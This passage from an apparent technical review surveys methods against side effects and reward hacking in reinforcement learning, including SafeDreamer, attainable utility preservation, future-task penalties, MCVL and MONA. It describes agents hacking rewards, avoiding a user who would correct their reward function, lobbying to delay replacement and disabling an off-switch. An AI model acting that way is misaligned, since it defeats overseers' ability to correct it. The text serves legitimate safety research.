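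The proof and the penalty cover only what is on the engineer's list. In these experiments, a humanoid robot that stayed upright while trampling everything in its path would commit no violation.

### Predicting costs from camera images

Huang and colleagues' system, SafeDreamer, combines a world model with a cost critic so that the agent can account for harm beyond the end of a short simulation. The world model compresses each camera image into an internal state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The cost critic and a reward critic then estimate the cost and reward beyond the predicted steps.

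One version plans before every action. It simulates many candidate action sequences and predicts the cost of each, scaled up to the length of a whole episode. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it selects those with the highest predicted return from among them. If too few do, it ignores reward and selects the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It samples new sequences around the best ones several times, takes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again. Another version avoids this slow planning by training a policy in advance on 15-step simulations, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

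Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to a target or push a box without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera input, the version trained in advance earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, and scored 94.3% lower on the benchmark's measure of safety violations. On two of the tasks, it matched the reward of DreamerV3, the system it is built on, which ignores safety violations.

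In the same experiments, a planner with a perfect world model (the exact simulator) but no cost critic struggled to stay safe among dense or moving obstacles. Its plans covered only a limited number of steps, and it had no estimate of the costs that came later. A critic also depends on the world model, because it cannot account for an obstacle that the model's internal state leaves out. SafeDreamer's ability to reduce costs changed greatly when Huang and colleagues changed the size of that internal state or the training signal that makes the model reconstruct images.

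Newer methods have come closer to zero violations. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports near-zero costs in 11 simulated environments, with a highest average cost of 0.03 over 1,500 test episodes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two ways for a filter to predict harm before it allows an action. When the filter simulated what would follow, the agent had no violations on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and its return was at least as high as that of agents trained by other methods. When the filter used a learned value estimate instead, violations still occurred, but much less often than with those other methods.

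In all these tests, the simulator reports every violation to the learning algorithm. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies a harder case, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings that contain few violations. The researchers used a model to generate the missing examples and added this method to three existing algorithms. For the algorithm with the worst record, the average cost of violations fell from 17.58 to 4.33, but average reward also fell, from 0.39 to 0.09. For another, cost fell from 8.66 to 3.08 and reward from 0.43 to 0.33. Even the best combination counted as safe on only 4 of 17 tasks.

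Researchers are also applying the approach to robots and driving systems, which work outside such simple test worlds. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses simulated futures with penalties for collisions to train robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It counts a task as a safe success only if the robot completes it without a collision. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a driving system's world model predicts both future road scenes and safety estimates, with guidance from a model trained on images and text. The engineer then relies on another learned model for part of the definition of harm, and that model can have gaps of its own.

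Gaps in a penalty matter more as the agent gets better at finding them. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers a highly capable agent that could gain by manipulating the people who update its reward function. Designers could add penalty terms that detect manipulation, but Holtman warns that an agent with enough at stake would have a strong motive to find loopholes in them. He instead adds a balancing term that gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not an update takes place, which removes the gain from manipulation. This works for one harm that he can describe precisely, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody thought of.

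### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. The reward depends only on delivering the box. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, and then another for scratching the floor, but they could never list every possible harm.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty that needs no list. It is based on the observation that actions with a large impact affect many goals at once. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The goal the designers should have specified is probably among those affected, even though nobody has written it down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right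 one once the designers have corrected the reward.

Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a value function Qᵢ for each of them. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

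Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

where R is the original reward and Scale(s) is the sum of the values for doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale makes the size of the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Here λ is a fixed number that the designer chooses.

In one of the test gridworlds, small worlds made of square cells, a crate blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it aside. Suppose three auxiliary goals have values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner changes these to 10, 2 and 3, for a penalty of 0 + 6 + 3 = 9. Pushing it aside changes them to 10, 7 and 6, for a penalty of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Each penalty is divided by the scale,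 24, and multiplied by λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues use. The agent therefore loses about 0.25 for pushing the crate into the corner and 0.03 for pushing it aside. The goal is worth 1, and at γ = 0.996 a detour of two steps reduces that by less than 0.01, so the agent takes the detour.

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues created 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. None of the functions described crates or corners, yet as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. This surprising result supports the claim that the attainable values of very different goals tend to rise and fall together.

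The penalty also discourages the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn any auxiliary reward, and the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly λ. If λ is 0.67, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.33, and if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

AUP also does little to discourage some kinds of reward hacking. The robot that re-scans one parcel barely changes what it could do next, so AUP would hardly penalise each scan. The method protects the designers' chance to correct the reward later, but until they do, the agent keeps maximising the reward it has. AUP also penalises harm to other people only to the extent that the harm changes what the agent itself could achieve.

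### What should the agent's actions be compared with?

A penalty on change needs a baseline to compare the results of the agent's action with. Turner and colleagues describe three. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline, which AUP uses, is the world that would result if the agent did nothing from now on.

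They compared these choices in five gridworlds. Besides the crate, the tests involved a person walking back and forth in the agent's way, an off-switch that the agent could disable, a vase on a conveyor belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect world model. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome in each test.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
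|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary agent | no | no | no | yes | yes |

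With the starting-state baseline, the agent went out of its way to stop the pallet, which an ordinary agent left alone. The agent didn't cause the pallet to move, but the movement changed the world from its starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by stopping it.

The inaction baseline also gave the agent an incentive to undo its own rescue. In the vase test, the agent earns its reward by pushing a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent never acted, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 0.05 per step and ten steps remain, leaving the vase in safety adds a total penalty of 0.5. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and it did so in the experiment after collecting the reward for the rescue. Under the stepwise baseline, the rescued vase stays intact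 if the agent does nothing, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone has no effect. The test also shows why the comparison has to extend far enough into the future. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent remains switched on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, a difference of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until the shutdown happens, the difference is 250. The version without a world model couldn't run this simulation, and it disabled the switch.

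### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore pay the agent a bonus for still being able to complete possible future tasks, so that any loss of ability acts as a penalty:

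r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that task's goal from state s. A goal three steps away is worth γ³, and an unreachable one is worth 0. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much the future counts. In the experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β they tried that still let the agent do its current task.

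A simpler alternative is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, a cook who has to break eggs for an omelette loses the reward anyway, so setting fire to the kitchen wouldn't reduce it further. The future-tasks bonus still falls more for a fire than for a broken egg, because a fire rules out many more tasks.

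The basic version of the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Suppose one possible future task is to fetch the dish, and γ is 0.9. If the agent takes the dish off the belt and keeps it three steps away, that task is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the person eats the sushi, the task is worth 0, so the agent can increase its bonus by taking the dish.

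To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with the state s_b that the world would be in if the agent had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start:

Vᵢ(s, s_b) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s_b))]

The agent now gets credit for a task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable by default. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the sushi and Nᵢ(s_b) would be infinite, so the fetching task is worth 0 whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in environments without randomness, this version gives the agent no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its current task.

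The gridworld results match the theory. With exact calculations, the agent without a baseline interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with a baseline never did. Both agents avoided the side effects in the other worlds, which were breaking a vase, jamming a box in a corner, and trapping boxes while collecting coins. The reversibility reward protected only the vase. Exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes, so Krakovna and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the values. With the network, the agent caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an ordinary agent. In the vase world, it still broke the vase in 12% of episodes.

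The designers no longer have to define harm, but they have to choose a distribution of future tasks and a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely future goal, which gives a world with a broken vase the same weight as one with an intact vase. They take the baseline as given and acknowledge that the right choice isn't obvious in many settings.

They also disagree with Turner and colleagues about when the comparison should start. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because the agent is now compared with doing nothing more, which would leave the vase broken. A baseline that runs from the start compares the outcome with staying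 at home, where the vase is intact, so it gives the agent a reason to close the door.

But a baseline from the start also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The future-tasks method probably shares that weakness. Krakovna and colleagues show that, without randomness, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, a method that penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. Agents using relative reachability put the vase back in the tests by Turner and colleagues, although the method passes that test when distant future states count as much as near ones. Neither team tried the other's counterexample. They disagree over whether the default world should include the agent's own earlier effects. Including them leaves the agent no reason to undo its damage, but excluding them gives it a reason to undo its good work.

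### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

AUP leaves the designer to choose λ by trial and error, and it requires a separate value function for every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove both requirements. They replace the value functions with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models or simple safety rules, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. They then adjust λ after every action:

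λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the loss observed after the action, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of undesirable outcomes that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati show that the long-run average loss then converges to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. They report that on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tracks ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, and the violation rates came close to the targets.

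The guarantee depends on someone being able to observe the loss afterwards. Harm that nobody detects counts as ℓ = 0 and makes the agent less cautious. The default action also has to be safe, since a large λ only pushes the agent towards it. The penalty uses absolute differences, as AUP does, so an action that every overseer rates as safer than the default is penalised as heavily as one they all rate as more dangerous by the same amount.

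### Predicting how a recommender changes its users

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show people, usually to maximise their engagement. Its choices can change what people want. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a system trained on long-term engagement has an incentive to shift its users towards them. Engagement figures don't reveal this shift, because a user with new preferences may click even more. This is another exploit that becomes more attractive with a longer horizon, because changing someone's preferences increases engagement only later.

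In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it will shift users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the network estimates what a user's next preferences will be. A fixed formula then converts those estimates into the probability of choosing each item, and training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new recommender, they let it choose the next list of items, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

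They then need a standard for judging the predicted shift. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad shift. They define a few shifts they consider safe and measure how far the predicted one departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences the same user would have had under a safe shift. Each product measures how much the user would value the item under those preferences. If a video is worth 0.9 to the user now but would have been worth 0.4 without the recommender's influence, it adds 0.5 to D.

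Because people's tastes change even without interference, Carroll and colleagues propose "natural preference shifts" as the safe baseline, rather than no change at all. They approximate these shifts by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. This baseline serves the same purpose as doing nothing in the gridworlds, and it has a similar drawback. If good recommendations lead a user to a lasting love of opera, the penalty would discourage that too, because it departs from the natural shifts. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

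They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a published model. The network predicted these shifts almost as well as a calculation that used the true model. By their measure, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement was 35% worse than a myopic one. The myopic recommender still pushed users' preferences towards the same spot, though less strongly. It was 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. That recommender was trained on much the same measure used to evaluate it, so the result shows that the system can learn to avoid the shifts its designers flagged. The simulation can't show whether real users would agree with the designers about which shifts to flag.

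## Can an agent use its present values to reject a change that would lead it to hack?

Designers who penalise predicted harm need a standard for judging it. One possible standard is what the agent in training valued before it found the exploit. If learning from the exploit would lead to behaviour that scores badly by those earlier values, the agent can refuse to learn from it. This helps only if the earlier values are closer to the true reward than the agent's current reward signal is.

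### Scoring a changed future with the present reward function

Suppose an agent pushes objects into a goal area. It earns 1 per step for each diamond there and loses 1 per step for each rock, but a switch changes the reward for rocks to +10. One plan keeps a diamond in the goal for ten steps. Another flips the switch and keeps a rock there for ten steps. Ignoring discounting, an agent that adds up the rewards it will actually receive expects 10 from the first plan and 100 from the second. An agent that scores the same predicted states with its current reward function values the first plan at 10 and the second at −10.

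In current-reward optimisation, an agent judges future states by its present reward function. R(S; Θ) is the reward that function Θ gives to state S. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, where Θₜ is the function in force at time t. A current-reward agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The "model lookahead" that Amodei and colleagues suggested is a version of this idea, which is older than their paper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

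Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, applied similar reasoning to agents that falsify their own observations. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would choose to use a "delusion box", which lets it pick its own observations. Hibbard instead has the agent infer a model of the world and calculate its utility from the state of that model. In one example, the agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. By watching the variable, the agent can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. With the delusion box on, it can only guess and would average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

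Hibbard also proved that such an agent will not rewrite its own utility function. The agent uses its present function to compare all possible rewrites, and its present policy is already the best one by that function. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain.

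*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved a related result for utility functions that depend only on parts of the state other than the delusion. It also described how an agent that is still learning which utility function is correct could get around this protection by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

### Resisting a correction or ignoring it

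A current-reward agent has to assume something about its later behaviour, because a new reward function would change how it acts. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares two assumptions. An agent that predicts how it would act after a change resists modification, because a later version with different goals would serve its present goals poorly. An agent that assumes it will keep following its present policy is indifferent to modification, and may damage itself as a result.

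Everitt and colleagues show how this affects the correction of mistakes in their version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the designers want diamonds but the reward function initially rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes them on its way to the goal. The agent can also walk round the user, or step on tiles that alter the reward function directly. The best ordinary agent changes the function to reward both objects and collects both. A current-reward agent that plans for changes avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. One that ignores possible changes neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds.

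Everitt and colleagues prove that the last agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if two conditions hold:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it cannot affect the world except through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, for example, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is state-based, meaning that the reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in force.

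They add a third condition for the agent that plans for changes, which is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Without this condition, the agent might tamper with the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Even when all three conditions hold, this agent may still have an incentive to preserve its current reward function.

Holtman's balancing term produces the indifferent kind of agent, which acts as if its reward function will never change. Holtman tested the term in a simulated car factory, where the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people replace its reward function with one that subtracts 2 for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can give up one of its ten petrol cars to lobby for a delay in the replacement. The agent never lobbied when it had the balancing term, but without the term it lobbied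 at every non-zero level of lobbying power Holtman tried, and at the highest levels the replacement never happened.

The drawback of indifference is that the agent doesn't protect the means of correcting it. Holtman warns that it may take apart its correction terminal for spare parts, or dismantle equipment that is useless under its present reward function.

None of these designs repairs a reward function that is wrong to begin with, such as the score in CoastRunners.

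### Checking an experience before learning from it

A current-reward agent needs a reward function that it can apply to imagined states. Most reinforcement learning agents only receive a number after each action, but they can learn a reward model that predicts this number. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, noted that an agent with both a reward model and a world model could use its current reward model to judge future outcomes while planning.

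*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses this idea to check training data. Its method, MCVL, applies to agents that store their experiences and learn from random samples of them. Each experience, called a transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. MCVL treats a new transition as a proposed change to the agent and decides whether to store it.

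The agent first trains its reward model and critic on a seed dataset that contains no reward hacking. After that, it handles each new transition as follows:

1. It compares the reward it received with the reward its model predicted. If the difference is below a threshold, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. Both train for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
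3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its present reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

Ĝ = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

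Here R is the learned reward model, and Q is the critic's estimate of the reward after the last simulated step. A copy's final score is the average of Ĝ over several runs.

MCVL therefore forecasts what the agent would learn and then how it would behave. It evaluates both forecasts using the agent's present estimate of reward, which hasn't yet been updated on the suspicious transition.

### The box and the button

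A small gridworld called Box Moving illustrates the procedure. The agent steps on arrows that move a box up or down, and the designers want the box to go up. In the safe version used for the seed data, the agent learns to move it up. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives an unintended reward of 5 when pressed. The policy with the highest observed reward repeatedly crosses the down arrows to press this cell, which moves the box the wrong way.

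When the agent first presses the button, its reward model has not been trained on the bonus, so it fails to predict the reward. The agent makes its two copies and trains each for 500 updates. The copy trained with the new transition learns to go back to the button, while the other keeps learning about the up arrows. MCVL then simulates 30 steps of each policy.

Suppose the frozen reward model predicts 0.1 per step for using the up arrows and −0.1 per step for going back to the button. With this experiment's discount factor, γ = 0.95, the weights on the 30 steps add up to about 15.7, so the two policies score about 1.6 and −1.6 over those steps. The critic's estimates for later steps are then added with a weight of about 0.21. The agent discards the transition unless the critic's estimate is much higher for the button policy.

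A surprising reward can be harmless. In another version of Box Moving, the bonus of 5 is on the top cell, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. In this version, MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that rejected every surprising transition did worse in the full version, because it also discarded useful information.

### What the guarantee covers

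Opryshko and colleagues give a guarantee in terms of ε, the largest error in a copy's final score. Suppose every score is within ε of the true return, which is the return under the true reward. In the worst case, MCVL overrates the copy with the new transition by ε and underrates the other by ε, so the comparison can be wrong by at most 2ε. Three results follow:

- If learning from the transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, MCVL rejects it.
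- If learning from it would raise the true return by more than 2ε, MCVL accepts it.
- If MCVL accepts a transition, the copy trained with it has a true return at most 2ε below that of the other copy.

The error has two sources. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward model, compared with the true reward, and ε_Q the largest error in the critic. If the simulation is exact and MCVL averages over enough runs,

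ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)]ε_R + γⁿε_Q

If γ = 0.95, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 with no simulated steps, because the score then relies entirely on the critic. With 30 steps, the bound is 15.7 × 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.26. Longer simulations lower the bound whenever ε_Q is greater than ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 here. Opryshko and colleagues expect this condition to hold usually, because the critic has not been trained on the behaviour of the forecast copies.

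The errors in the two scores may also partly cancel, since the same frozen networks score both copies from the same starting states. But the bound applies to only one transition at a time, so many small losses can still add up. More importantly, ε_R measures the distance from the true reward, so the guarantee is strong only if the reward model is already nearly right, including in the states the exploit would lead to.

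### Seven tasks with built-in exploits

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. They added it to two standard algorithms, DDQN for the gridworlds and TD3 for the robots.

| Task | The exploit | Source of the seed data |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A button pays 5 but leads the agent to push the box the wrong way | A version without the button |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time | A version with the supervisor always present |
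| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | A version without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | A version without the switch |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50, once | Random actions |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a faulty sensor and a large bonus | Random actions |
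| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground triggers a similar fault | Random actions |

They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared MCVL with two baselines: the same algorithm without the check, and an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. Without the check, the algorithms hacked the reward. MCVL's average true performance was comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. In three of the gridworlds, MCVL reached high true performance sooner than the oracle, perhaps because rejecting disruptive transitions early made learning easier.

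On the robot tasks, MCVL did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the seed data, so it was not avoiding exploits simply by ceasing to learn. However, two of its ten Ant runs and one of its HalfCheetah runs ended below the worst oracle run.

Each check takes a lot of computation. For Reacher, it requires 20,000 training updates and 10,000 simulated steps. This is practical only because the reward model's predictions are usually close enough to make checks rare. Average training time rose from 75 to 135 minutes on Reacher (a factor of 1.8), from 68 to 206 on Ant (3.0) and from 65 to 272 on HalfCheetah (4.2).

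### Why the forecast has to be long

In further tests in Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after each single training update, and the check no longer prevented hacking reliably. One update barely changes the agent's behaviour. By the time it does change, the critic and reward model have already learned to value the exploit, so the judge approves. Forecasting hundreds of updates on a separate copy reveals the change in behaviour while the judge still has its old values. When the forecast was too short, the agent still learned the hack, but more slowly.

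The simulated runs must also be long enough. In early trials with much shorter runs, an honest policy sometimes had to cross several low-reward states to reach a better region, while the hacking policy stayed where it was and scored higher. Longer runs fixed this. They only had to last until the agent reached the better region, because the estimator assigned that region a high value.

Punishing suspicious transitions worked less well than discarding them, though it might have been expected to teach the agent to avoid them. Transitions with large negative rewards built up in the store, and both copies trained on them during later forecasts. As a result, the copy meant to show what the exploit would lead to failed to learn the exploit, and the two copies behaved too similarly for the check to distinguish them.

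### How much does the check add?

MCVL combines a reward model trained on clean data with a check on new transitions. To separate their effects, Opryshko and colleagues tried a simpler method, which freezes the reward model after training it on the seed data and then trains the agent on the model's predictions. The agent accepts every transition but ignores the reward attached to it. This method matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks.

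In those five tasks, the agent did not need to forecast what it would learn, because stopping it from learning about the bonus was enough. The protection came from replacing the faulty reward signal with a standard formed where the exploit was absent or too hard to find by chance.

The two exceptions differ. In Absent Supervisor, MCVL stayed level with the oracle, while the agent with the frozen model did far worse, with nine of its ten runs ending below the worst oracle run. The frozen-model agent's observed reward was also low, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the frozen model rather than the task's loophole. In Tomato Watering, the frozen model led to ordinary reward hacking. But MCVL used a special transition model in that task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, as Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge. Absent Supervisor is therefore the only task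 in which the check clearly improved average true performance.

The difference may be bigger in harder tasks. On Ant, one run with the frozen model drove the predicted return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. Leike and colleagues saw the same pattern in an Atari game, where an agent trained on a frozen reward model earned increasing predicted reward as its game score fell sharply. They recommend continuing to collect human feedback during training so that people can correct such errors. MCVL also keeps updating its reward model, but only on the task's own rewards from transitions it has accepted. Whether that is enough in a complex environment remains to be tested.

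### Compared with staying close to a safe policy

Another defence keeps the agent near a policy that is known to be safe. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024, the agent maximises

F(π) = J(π) − λD(π, π_safe)

where J is the observed return and D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. A larger λ holds the agent closer to the safe policy. The difficulty is that a large improvement can differ from the safe policy as much as a hack does.

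Suppose the safe policy has an observed return of 10, the best honest policy 14 and the hacking policy 30. Let the honest policy be at distance 2 from the safe one and the hacking policy at distance 3. The honest policy beats the safe one only if 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the hacking policy only if 14 − 2λ > 30 − 3λ, so λ must be above 16. No λ satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy were at distance 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

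Opryshko and colleagues made this calculation for the four gridworlds, using policies they had already trained. They tried two measures of distance and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In Rocks and Diamonds, no suitable λ existed for any of the ten seeds under any combination. One existed for at most 60% of seeds in Box Moving and at most 30% in Tomato Watering. Absent Supervisor had the best results, with a suitable λ for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on the combination.

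The calculation shows that the penalty often cannot rank the three policies correctly, but it doesn't test agents trained with that penalty. The result also depends on the choice of safe policy. Here the safe policy was the one that stopped learning after the seed data, and a stronger one would be closer to the best honest policy. MCVL doesn't need a safe policy, but it does need hack-free data, which in these experiments was the same seed data used to train the safe policy.

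### What the present values must already get right

Without any seed data, MCVL hacked the reward in Box Moving just as the unprotected algorithm did. Only 300 training steps in the safe version were enough to protect all ten runs, even though most had not yet found the best policy there. Keeping hacking out of the seed data is harder. For the gridworlds, the researchers had to know about each exploit to build a version without it. For the robot tasks, they could use random movements, because a robot moving at random is unlikely to run fast enough, or hold still for long enough, to trigger the bonus. Random data would not protect against an exploit that is easy to find by chance.

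The agent's values also have to carry over to the environment where it will work. Putting ten supervisors instead of one in Absent Supervisor changed only how the environment looked, but MCVL detected harmful transitions less consistently because the networks' reward predictions became inaccurate.

In Tomato Watering, a sound reward model was not enough to prevent hacking. The bucket changes what the agent observes, so a forecast of its observations would show a garden full of watered tomatoes. MCVL avoided the exploit only when the researchers gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. Hibbard likewise addressed the delusion box by having the agent judge the modelled world rather than its observations, but here the researchers supplied the model, so the agent did not have to learn it.

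In the other tasks, the researchers also simulated the two copies with the environment's true dynamics. They repeated the experiment with a learned transition model only in Box Moving, using a small network trained on 50 episodes of random actions. MCVL again matched the oracle. Both copies are simulated in the same model, so the model only has to rank them correctly, but nobody has shown that a learned model can do this for a robot like Ant.

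Some exploits pass the check because the agent already values them. Opryshko and colleagues give CoastRunners as an example. A reward model trained on ordinary races would learn to predict reward for hitting targets. It would therefore predict the boat's rewards in the lagoon, and most transitions would enter the store unchecked. Even if MCVL ran a check, the circling policy would probably get the higher score. They recommend combining MCVL with better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

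An agent can also wrongly reject a correction to its reward. If it learns to value the wrong thing from the seed data and the designers then correct the reward, the corrected rewards will differ from the model's predictions, and the policy they lead to will score badly by the agent's present values. MCVL would therefore reject the correction for the same reason it rejects a hack. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences in this way. Telling a correction from an exploit requires information outside the agent's present values, such as who changed the reward.

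## Should the overseer look ahead instead of the agent?

A person overseeing the agent may be able to tell a correction from an exploit, and could also judge where the agent's actions will lead. The agent would then not need to look ahead itself. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Each action earns only its own reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

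The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that works only by combining two or more steps. The parcel-sorting robot does this when it disables the detector and then re-scans one parcel. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues want a method that works even when the overseer would not recognise the hack. Preparation for a hack tends to look pointless to anyone who doesn't know what it is for, and their method relies on this.

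### Where the foresight comes from

At step i, an ordinary agent chooses the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

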